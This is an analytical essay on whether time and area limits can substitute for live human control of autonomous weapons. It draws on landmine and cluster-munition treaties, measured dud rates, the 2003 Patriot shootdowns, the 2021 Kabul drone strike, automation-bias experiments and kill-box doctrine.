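Hague Convention VIII of 1907, as published by the U.S. Department of State, covers contact mines at sea and torpedoes. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. For anchored mines that stay in place, governments promise only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, which the convention does not specify.

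The one-hour limit on a drifting mine starts when control ends. A similar rule could start a countdown when a jammed drone loses its link, which would settle what the drone should do next, a question the ICRC's proposals leave open. The countdown would have to be much shorter than an hour, though, because drones move much faster than mines. In a current of four kilometres an hour, a mine drifts four kilometres in that hour, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in under two and a half minutes.

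The convention has large gaps. It applies only if every country in the war has joined it, and countries whose mines didn't meet its rules had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. According to an article titled *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since. It also leaves out modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention shaped customary law, so its limits had some effect.

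### A fence or a timer

The CCW's *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets much more exact limits. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can protect civilians by fencing off the mines or putting timers on them.

An army that fences off its mines must mark the perimeter, keep civilians out, have soldiers monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving. It can skip these steps if the mines self-destruct on a timer, but no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. The mines also need a back-up, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in at most 1% of those. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must always have both mechanisms.

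This is probably the closest existing law comes to the strongest claim for time and area limits. If the timer is good enough, nobody has to watch the mines or keep people away from them. But the protocol requires soldiers to monitor a fenced area, so a boundary alone is not enough. An army may use certain mines that throw fragments in one direction for up to 72 hours without a fence, but the unit that placed them must stay close by and keep civilians out.

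The protocol also has exceptions. An army no longer has to maintain a fence if enemy action forces it out of the area and makes doing so impossible. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance need a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons that nobody can switch off closely follows the wording of that clause. For older anti-personnel mines, governments could postpone the timer requirements for up to nine years, and Belarus invoked this provision in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

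### Promised and measured failure rates

The best case for timers is in the United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for an earlier CCW expert group. American testers had tested 66,258 self-destructing mines at a proving ground and found none live after 15 days. The paper measures danger in "mine-years", the number of mines multiplied by how long they stay active, and estimates that the protocol's standards reduce mine-years by 99.6%. A rough calculation gives the same answer. If nine mines in ten last 30 days and the tenth lasts 120, the average is 39 days, which is about 0.4% of the 30 years an ordinary mine might last.

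Results in the field were worse than in tests. In 2002 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the promised reliability of American mines with what clearance workers found after the 1991 Gulf War. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined the M85 bomblet, which Israel had fired into southern Lebanon in 2006. Bomblets are small charges that a cluster munition scatters over an area. The M85 should explode on landing, and a self-destruct mechanism should set it off if it doesn't. Many governments considered it the most reliable bomblet available.

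| Weapon | Promised failure rate | Failure rate found |
|---|---|---|
| US self-destructing mines, Gulf War | 0.01% | At least 1.7% |
| US RAAM anti-tank mines, Army study of 2000 | 0.01% | Over 7% with a short timer, over 10% with a long one |
| M85 bomblets, Lebanon | Under 1% | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three sites |

The 1.7% comes from dividing 1,977 duds, which a clearance company found in one of seven sectors of Kuwait, by the 117,634 mines that US forces reported using in the whole war. At the promised rate, all of those mines together should have left about 12 duds. The Department of Defense replied that the company's data were unreliable because the company had counted 746 RAAM mines when US forces had fired only 432. But even without any RAAM mines, 1,231 duds remain, about 100 times the number expected at the promised rate.

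The department's better defence is the 2002 paper's statement that the mines found after the war had broken before they activated and were therefore harmless. Later tests give this some support. In one, 66 of 564 mines from a system called Volcano failed, but the testers classed only one as a hazardous dud. But clearance workers in Kuwait told GAO they had seen what they thought were American Gator mines explode untouched more than a year after the war. King and colleagues also reject the idea of a harmless dud, at least for bomblets, because rough handling can arm a bomblet that failed to arm itself.

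The protocol allows up to 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within their set period, which is a very lenient standard. A count of duds can't establish whether a mine meets it, because the limit doesn't cover mines that never activated. Even if every dud in Kuwait was live, the 1.7% rate would be well within the limit, although the true rate could be higher because nobody counted the duds in the other sectors or in Iraq.

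The M85 did badly in combat partly because the tests had been too easy. Testers fired it on to hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works, so the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. In Lebanon, some bomblets were damaged as they left the shell or spun too fast, which jammed their arming mechanism and disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism. Estimates of how much a back-up helps assume that it works about as often as usual when the main mechanism has failed, but this can be badly wrong if the same fault disables both. A drone that runs its clock, geofence and self-destruct command on one computer has the same weakness.

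American officials defended the battery back-up because it doesn't need any mechanism to work. A mine stays lethal if its self-destruct timer breaks, but it still becomes safe when its battery runs flat. An electric drone's battery gives only part of this protection, because running flat doesn't make the warhead safe.

The amount of contamination also depends on how many weapons are used. Even a failure rate of 1% would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025). If an army sends out 1,000 drones and self-destruction fails in 10% of those that find no target, it leaves at most 100 armed wrecks. Autonomous aircraft will probably cause far less lasting contamination than mines and bomblets have, unless they become as cheap and numerous.

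### Fences, records and casualties

There is less evidence about whether armies mark and monitor their minefields. GAO reports that in the Gulf War, US forces did not always record or mark dangerous areas when they should have. The war was five years before the 1996 rules, so this indicates how hard the task is, not how well armies have followed the protocol. The US government's mine totals also differ. The services reported 117,634 mines to GAO, while the paper for the CCW group gives 165,030.

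For scattered mines, the protocol now requires a record of the area's reference points, the number and type of mines, the date and time of laying, and the self-destruct period. An army could keep the same kind of record every time it activates a drone, which would be much less work than mapping a minefield. Investigators could then check whether a strike had broken the limit, even if they couldn't read the software in the wreckage.

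Casualty figures can't show whether time limits work. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, but that count includes unexploded ordnance, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024 and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, according to MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025). Neither figure separates mines with timers from those without. The American paper claims no known civilian casualties from US self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, but after a war it is often impossible to tell which device killed someone.

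### Why people and vehicles got different rules

In December 1997, a year and a half after governments agreed on the amended protocol, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines (National Academies Press). By late 2025 the treaty had 166 members, or 85% of the world's countries, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). The ban makes no exception for mines with timers. States have never agreed on a similar ban for anti-vehicle mines.

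The most likely reason is what sets each mine off. Anyone's footstep can trigger an anti-personnel mine, and in most places most people are civilians. A 30-day timer makes the mine indiscriminate for a shorter time, so it protects a child who comes along the following spring but not one who comes on the third day. An anti-vehicle mine takes more weight to trigger, so civilians on foot usually won't set it off.

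This is a difference of degree, since an anti-vehicle mine cannot distinguish a bus from a troop carrier. The American paper quotes a July 2002 Reuters report about a mine that killed 13 bus passengers in Afghanistan. Military value must also have counted, since the ICRC describes weapons treaties as a balance between military usefulness and risks to people, and armies had fewer substitutes for a mine that stops tanks.

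A ban is also easier to check than a failure rate. An inspector can find out whether an army has anti-personnel mines, but would need thousands of realistic trials to learn whether 10% or 15% of them fail to self-destruct. King and colleagues concluded that nobody could accurately assess compliance with a maximum failure rate for cluster munitions.

The United States drew the opposite conclusion and kept its self-destructing mines. It offered to join the ban by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives, and destroyed millions of mines without timers. American officials could fairly argue that most of the suffering came from mines that last for decades. The disagreement was partly about whether the danger lay in how long a mine stays active or in what it attacks, and most states wanted to deal with both.

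### Fewer than ten submunitions

The same question came up with cluster munitions ten years later. Several governments wanted to exempt bomblets with self-destruct mechanisms from a planned ban, and the M85 was their main example. The report by King and colleagues came out shortly before the final negotiations, and the ban did not exempt bomblets just for having a self-destruct mechanism.

Instead, the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) leaves outside its ban a munition that meets five conditions:

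- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

Sensor-fuzed weapons fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because their sensors pick the target. They typically search a small patch of ground for a few seconds as they fall. Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions, lists them among the acceptable alternatives. An organisation can therefore strongly oppose indiscriminate weapons and still accept one that picks its own target within very tight limits on time and area.

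The exclusion sets no maximum area, search time or failure rate. It relies on features that an inspector can check on the weapon itself, one of which in effect caps engagements at nine. More than 100 countries have joined a treaty that fixes such a number in advance, although Türkiye objected to doing so in the 2026 talks. An army can still exceed the cap by firing more munitions.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

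In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to leave the mine ban. They cited military threats from Russia, which never joined it, according to Nation Thailand's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* (2025). Ukraine announced its withdrawal in June. In July it tried to suspend its obligations, which Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls unlawful. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) lists the European withdrawals among the main setbacks for the treaty.

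A state that leaves the ban but remains in the 1996 protocol must again choose between fencing off its mines and using mines that self-destruct after a set time. The older limits therefore matter more now, and how well mines self-destruct is again a practical question along the border with Russia. This is a reason to agree on detailed limits for autonomous weapons even if some governments would prefer a ban, because the limits may still apply when the ban fails.

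A promised safety feature can also make it easier for a government to justify a weapon it would otherwise have to give up. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention as well, and Norwegian People's Aid cites the country's withdrawal notice as an example of the claim that newer self-destruct mechanisms have largely solved the humanitarian problem. The organisation rejects this claim and finds no new product that changes the M85 results. An army could use a time and area limit to justify a drone in the same way.

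### How well the comparison fits aircraft

An autonomous aircraft is better than a mine in two respects. It may operate for minutes or hours instead of weeks, and its detector can reject most civilian vehicles, while anything heavy enough sets off an anti-vehicle mine. But the aircraft can reach a far larger area. We can compare the two weapons by multiplying the area, the time, and the chance that the weapon strikes a civilian vehicle it meets. The figures for the minefield are assumptions, and those for the drones come from the earlier examples.

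| Weapon | Area | Time | Chance of striking a civilian vehicle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle minefield, 1 km by 100 m | 0.1 km² | 30 days | 1 | 72 |
| Drone, 50 km square | 2,500 km² | 6 hours | 0.01 | 150 |
| Drone, 2 km square | 4 km² | 15 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On this crude measure, the wide-zone drone is about twice as dangerous as the minefield, even though it is a hundred times better at telling vehicles apart and operates for less than a hundredth of the time. The small-zone drone is thousands of times safer than either. The wide-zone drone would score only 1.5 if its detector made a hundredth as many mistakes. The measure doesn't account for the fact that vehicles can cross a minefield without touching a mine, that a single drone can't search its whole zone at once, and that a drone with one warhead can strike only once. Even so, it shows that comparing drones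 to mines overstates the danger of some drones and may understate the danger of others.

Area limits also protect people differently for mines and drones. A minefield stays where it is, so a fence and a sign, whose size the protocol prescribes, can keep civilians out. The boundary of a drone's zone exists only in its software, so a farmer driving across it has no way of knowing. An army could publish its zones, as the 1907 convention requires for sea mines that nobody is watching, but on land this would usually warn the enemy too. Without a warning, civilians depend entirely on the commander's forecast and the drone's detector.

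Some weapons now fall between the two categories. At a press conference hosted by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, Landmine Monitor's researchers said that pictures posted by Russian forces indicate they deliver at least six types of mine by drone. A drone that itself lands beside a road and explodes when a vehicle passes is arguably a mine under the 1996 definition, which covers munitions on or near the ground that are set off by the presence of a person or vehicle. If the drone takes off again and chases the vehicle, its status is much less clear, and an army could choose that design to avoid the rules on mines.

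## What does live control catch that a limit cannot?

Soldiers who monitor a fenced minefield can react if a child climbs over the fence, but nobody can do the same when a drone with no link to an operator attacks. How much protection people lose depends on what an operator would have noticed, and in several well-documented cases operators missed a great deal.

### Five events on one road

Suppose two identical drones hunt armoured vehicles along the same two kilometres of road for the same ten minutes. A pilot watches through the first drone's camera and can steer it away. The second has no radio and relies on its time and area limit.

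In the sixth minute, a bus pulls up beside a vehicle that the drone is about to hit. The pilot can break off the attack if the bus is in the picture and there is enough time. If the pilot needs three seconds to react and the drone needs two more to turn away, a bus that arrives in the last five seconds arrives too late. At 60 kilometres an hour, it covers 83 metres in that time. Nobody can steer the second drone away, and its limit doesn't protect the bus passengers, though it does protect people on other roads.

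Next, a crew climbs out with their hands up. Their vehicle is still a military objective, so the pilot could let them walk clear before destroying it. The second drone strikes whether or not they are clear, because the vehicle still matches its target profile. A shorter time limit helps less here than it does with traffic, because people often surrender in response to an attack. A crew that has just seen the vehicle ahead explode may surrender half a minute later, well within any useful time limit.

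The pilot may notice that a decoy has left no tracks or that nobody goes near it, though armies build decoys to fool people as well as software. Striking a decoy wastes a munition and endangers anyone living nearby. The pilot's main advantage is that after watching one plywood tank burn, they can call off attacks on the others, while a group of drones with no communication links will keep attacking them until the time limit expires or the drones run out.

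The attack may also lose its military purpose, for example because of a ceasefire or because friendly troops have taken the road. A camera seldom shows this, so the pilot depends on headquarters to report it. The time limit helps in this case, since the second drone will stop within ten minutes even if everyone has forgotten about it.

Whether live control catches a malfunction depends on what breaks. A pilot can see that the detector has marked a farm truck as a target, an error that no time or area limit would catch. A pilot may also notice that the drone is at the wrong village when its navigation fails. But if the radio fails too, only something independent of it, such as a separate timer, can stop the drone. The operator of the experimental drone on Salisbury Plain could still end its flight, but the Australian crew could not because their drone did not respond to commands.

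### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All of this assumes that the pilot notices the bus and acts. Human operators were supervising Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, when it destroyed two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

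On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the operators' screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

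Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types Iraq was likely to have. The Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They could decide whether to fire and could abort, but they relied on the computer to detect and identify the target.

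Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. After the first accident, commanders had tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until somebody made them ready. According to Hawley, radar interference then created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired automatically. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the jet.

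The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official summary, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries, so his more detailed account deserves weight, but the public record doesn't settle whether anyone meant to fire. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

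*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) notes that the two accidents made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one in 20,000 of the coalition's roughly 41,000 sorties. The share of wrong engagements was still high because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The number of look-alikes per target also matters for supervised weapons.

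An area limit might have saved the Tornado. Its crew was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, and the Defense Science Board later called for safe return corridors. If Patriot had been unable to fire into such a corridor, nobody would have needed to recognise the aircraft within a minute. But the corridor would also have given Iraqi missiles a protected path, a serious weakness in an air-defence system.

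### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had little time and no pictures, the Americans who struck a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had cameras overhead all day. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces had received intelligence that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

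General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, described the day at a 2021 press briefing. Up to six MQ-9 drones were watching a suspect compound when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The strike team followed it for about eight hours while men loaded and unloaded bags and jugs. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into another compound, and two minutes later a missile hit it. The team had reported two adult men at the scene, but the explosion killed three men and seven children.

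The driver was an aid worker, and the supposed explosives were containers of water. The Air Force inspector general found that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* (2021). The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and reports no violation of the law of war.

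Long observation may have made the first mistake harder to correct, because the team took each new stop as more evidence of a plot. They also had only the two minutes after the car arrived to determine who was near it. McKenzie said they struck then because the car was stationary, which they expected to reduce the danger to civilians.

A tight time and area limit would not have prevented these deaths, because the same people, acting on the same mistaken belief, would have drawn a small zone around the compound. A rule restricting strikes to objects that are military by nature would have prevented them, because the target was a Toyota Corolla. Live control at least left a chance that someone would see the child before launch.

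Inquiries like those into the Patriot and Kabul cases follow disasters. When an operator sees a child and calls off a strike, there is usually no public report, so these cases can't show how often live control fails.

### How far people trust a machine's advice

Automation bias, or excessive reliance on automated advice, is one cause of failure. Experiments can measure it more directly because researchers know the right answer and can give wrong advice on purpose.

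*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Each trial showed eight pictures of places, marked as containing enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether the mark had been for enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

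When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its advice was random. The task was deliberately unlike real target identification. The mark had gone by the time the robot spoke, so people could check its advice only against their memory, whereas a pilot who doubts the software's identification of a truck can look at the truck again.

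*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Everyone classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and people could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

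The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as from an AI (6.5%), so some of these changes may be ordinary deference to a colleague. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, but the totals suggest that this figure includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, which makes it weak evidence of distrust. Distrust can be deadly, though. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's computer.

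The cadets' better results fit a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Training and a chance to check the system's output probably reduce over-trust a good deal, though the cadets answered a 12-minute survey and were not tired, frightened or under fire.

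Better software may not make supervision easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. If a detector wrongly marks one look-alike in 10,000, its supervisor may go months without seeing a mistake and then have seconds to catch one. The general who asked Hawley to study the Patriot accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

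### Between a pilot and no link at all

An army that can't keep a full video link may still be able to keep an abort-only link, which carries one command to the weapon and sends nothing back, so the weapon doesn't reveal itself by transmitting. The command can also be short and sent slowly, which makes it harder to jam. At the same transmitter power, a link carrying 100 bits a second puts 20,000 times as much energy into each bit as one carrying two million. But the receiver is on the weapon, often close to the enemy's jammers, and the attack continues if the command doesn't arrive.

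The operator who can abort the attack receives no images from the weapon. They can call it off if headquarters announces a ceasefire or nearby soldiers report a surrender, but they can't respond to a bus that nobody has reported. Patriot operators also had an abort command when a Patriot missile shot down an F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

With renewable permission, a weapon shuts down unless it receives fresh permission at set intervals, so a failed link ends the mission instead of letting it continue. If headquarters stops renewing after a ceasefire, a weapon with a ten-minute interval can continue for at most ten minutes. But jamming also ends many legitimate missions. A six-hour search with ten-minute intervals needs 35 renewals. If each has a 90% chance of getting through, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. With hourly intervals, the search needs only five renewals,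 and the chance rises to 59%. Repeating each message would help against brief interference but much less against a jammer that stays on. Commanders would therefore want long intervals, which give more time for something to go wrong.

The standby launchers in Iraq had a similar permission gate. According to Hawley, it failed because the officer who opened it thought the order would only prepare the launchers, but it caused them to fire. A renewal button therefore needs an exact meaning. An operator who intends to allow ten more minutes of searching should not also approve a new target type or a larger zone by pressing it.

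A second aircraft can supply the missing pictures by watching the zone from a distance and sending video to a person, who also needs an abort link to the weapon. This comes close to full live control, and the weapon itself doesn't have to transmit. The main difficulty is coverage. With the 60-degree camera in the earlier example, the observing aircraft has to fly at about 1,730 metres to fit two kilometres of road into one picture, and from there a six-metre truck is less than six pixels long. The aircraft would need a zoom lens, which shows less of the road at once, or a second observer.

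Adding observers also helps less if they share the same belief. The team in Kabul had six drones overhead and still didn't correct its mistake. The Patriot units near Karbala reinforced each other's mistakes. A better check would be an observer who judges the images before hearing what the weapon's crew or software has concluded. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, CBS News reported.

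| Arrangement | Connection needed | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Full live control | Pictures from the weapon and commands to it | All five events, if someone notices or hears in time and the link works |
| Observing aircraft with an abort link | Pictures from the observer and commands to the weapon | Civilian vehicles, surrender, some decoys and visible malfunctions, plus a lapsed purpose if headquarters reports it |
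| Abort-only link | Commands to the weapon | A lapsed purpose, and other events that somebody else reports |
| Renewable permission | A short message to the weapon at each interval | The same events as an abort-only link, but only at the next renewal, plus loss of contact |
| Time and area limit alone | None | A lapsed purpose once the period ends, and malfunctions that leave the boundary or timer working |

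### When a tight limit could match poor supervision

In the earlier farmland example, an unsupervised search of a two-kilometre square led to an average of 0.03 wrong strikes in 15 minutes and 0.26 in six hours. An operator supervising the six-hour search would have to prevent about 88% of its wrong strikes to make it as safe as the unsupervised 15-minute search. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice slightly more than 88% of the time, while the people in the robot experiments gave way to disagreement more often than not. Neither group had to stay alert for six hours, so a tight limit could plausibly prevent as many wrong strikes as a tired supervisor, or more.

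The case for substituting limits for live control is strongest when the supervisor knows nothing beyond what the weapon's software has already processed. A crew member who sees only a symbol on a screen and has a minute to approve it adds little protection, and Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A brief search of a closed-off stretch of road might well be safer than a long search under that kind of supervision. Adding a supervisor to the brief search would be safer still, unless the commander drew a larger zone because someone was watching.

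Even mediocre live supervision is better than a tight limit when the decisive information appears after activation and somebody could pass it on. A distracted pilot might still see a crew with their hands up, or hear over the radio that refugees are on the road. A drone with no link to an operator would strike the crew's vehicle if the vehicle matched the target profile, even in the first minute of a ten-minute period.

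## When is a limit too wide to constrain anything?

A drone limited to searching one road for ten minutes may be safer than one on a long search under a tired supervisor. But a commander who sends the same drone across half a province for a day has also set a time and area limit. Critics object that such a wide limit lets an army claim human control when nobody knows what the drone will meet. Many of their arguments come from Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate by demanding "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

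### Fuel is already a limit

Every drone runs out of fuel or battery, so it is limited in time and area before anyone writes an order. An army could set the Harop's limits at its advertised nine hours and 1,000 kilometres and truthfully report that it had limited both, but this would not restrict the drone any further.

A time or area limit adds a constraint when it is tighter than the limit already set by the weapon's fuel. Article 36's *Target profiles*, a discussion paper from August 2019, distinguishes how far a weapon can travel from where it may search and strike by itself, since the user can switch on the search for only part of the flight. A zone of 10 by 10 kilometres is about 1/31,000 of the area the Harop can reach, so it clearly constrains the weapon.

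But a limit can be tighter than the one fuel already imposes and still be very wide. A zone covering half the area a Harop can reach would be two and a half times as large as Ukraine. Article 36 adds that drawing a boundary does not by itself give a commander adequate information about what is inside.

### Whatever the commander intends

The US directive measures the limits against the commander's own intentions, so a zone of any size can qualify if the commander intends it. Human Rights Watch (2023) finds the requirement of "appropriate" human judgment just as open-ended. It also points to a new line in the directive's glossary, under which minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. It replies that never engaging may be the right choice for a weapon without meaningful human control.

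Defenders of commander judgment answer that policy limits what commanders may intend. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), American policy doesn't require manual control of the weapon, but it requires people to decide how, when, where and why forces will use it. Someone must also determine that the use will follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. A commander who intends an unlawful search therefore breaks the policy even if the drone stays inside its permitted area.

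*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues more broadly that the law governs reliance on a weapon's autonomous functions just as it governs reliance on its other capabilities. Attackers may sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, while other attacks may need a great deal of direct human involvement. If that is right, an officer who knows the ground is better placed than a diplomat in Geneva to choose the size of a zone.

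The law restricts what a commander may intend, but it is vague about how large the area can be. Article 36 (2016) gives the example of a weapon that strikes individual vehicles within a group of fighting vehicles. This might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the group spreads out, the commander knows less about each vehicle's surroundings, until a legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Article 36 argues that the law alone doesn't fix the point at which this happens. An army that relies on the law to limit the area therefore ends up relying on its commanders' judgment again.

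Article 36 doesn't propose a number either. Its proposed rule is that users control the area and duration so that a commander can fulfil the legal obligations for that attack. This makes the size of the zone depend on what the commander knows, rather than on what the commander intends, as the directive does. A commander can sincerely intend to search 2,500 square kilometres of farmland but can't honestly claim to know who is there. In its comments on the UN draft, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, Article 36 supported limits on targets, duration, area and scale, but said the lack of a clear duty on users to understand the system and its potential effects where they use it was a major gap.

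A standard based on information is also easier to investigate than one based on intent. After a bad strike, an inquiry can ask to see the pictures the commander relied on, but it can do little to disprove a claim about what the commander intended. Stop Killer Robots would want more than either standard, because it worries that talks focused on compliance with the law may downplay the wider importance of human control.

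### Kill boxes

Defenders of wide zones have a real precedent in the kill box, a block of ground and the airspace above it where forces may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up. Planners drew the first kill boxes in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery, according to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022).

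*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes the kill boxes of the 1991 Gulf War as 30 nautical miles (about 56 kilometres) long and slightly less wide. At the latitude of Baghdad, such a box covers about 2,600 square kilometres, almost the same as the 50-kilometre square in the earlier examples. American forces kept this size in Kosovo and at first in Afghanistan. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners made each box divisible into nine squares of about 18.5 kilometres on a side.

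Armies could use boxes this large because people still chose the targets inside them. In the Gulf War, US Air Force pilots known as "killer scouts" supplied target information to the other aircraft assigned to a box. *JP 3-09*, the US military's joint manual on fire support, lets crews attack in a kill box without calling the ground commander or having a controller direct each strike. But a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately", and crews must still follow the rules of engagement and the law of war and decide whether a target is military. According to SIPRI, some states go further and presume that everything in such a zone is a legitimate target.

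The other controls mostly protect friendly forces. Restrictions keep aircraft and troops that aren't taking part out of the kill box, and commanders publish its type, starting time and duration over their own communications systems, which don't reach farmers. If an army sent a drone with no communications link into an open kill box, the controls that prevent friendly fire would still apply, but there would be no pilot to use the judgment that protected the farmers.

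Kill boxes also show how hard it is to keep a zone up to date. Fillman and DeFore recommend that every box appear on the airspace control order, the official plan for who may use which airspace and when. In the opening stages of past large operations, commanders may have updated that order up to 12 times a day. At that rate, a drone searching for six hours without a link would miss about three updates. A review that began in 2020 found that the 2014 and 2018 editions of the kill box manual contained instructions that the forces' software couldn't carry out. After a test in 2021, staff still had to track each box's status by hand.

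In the American system, usually only a division commander or someone more senior may set up a free-fire area, where any weapon may fire without further coordination. A unit of any size may set up a no-fire area, which keeps out both strikes and their effects, with exceptions for self-defence and for missions that the unit's headquarters approves. A similar arrangement would suit autonomous weapons well. An army could require more senior approval for wider autonomous search zones, while letting any unit remove a village from one.

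### Pressure to widen the zone

Critics expect tight limits to widen over time. Roff and Moyes (2016) make this argument about the legal term "attack" in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They argue that people must make legal judgments at the tactical level, about particular attacks. If autonomous weapons lead armies to treat ever larger operations as one attack, a commander could make one judgment for a whole campaign, with very little information about any single strike. Article 36 (2016), where Moyes is managing partner, adds that national reviews of new weapons are a poor safeguard because the weapons would themselves weaken the tests reviewers apply.

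A commander could also widen a zone for ordinary tactical reasons. Suppose scouts see a tank unit in a two-kilometre square, but the drones won't be ready for an hour. Tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If the commander enlarges the zone to be sure of including them, it becomes a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres, larger than the 50-kilometre square. The commander is still targeting the same tanks but now knows almost nothing about what surrounds them.

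Sari (2026) observes that armies have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against military objectives by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning adds to the pressure to widen limits because it can recognise targets in more changeable surroundings. Sari therefore expects armies to use autonomous targeting against more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

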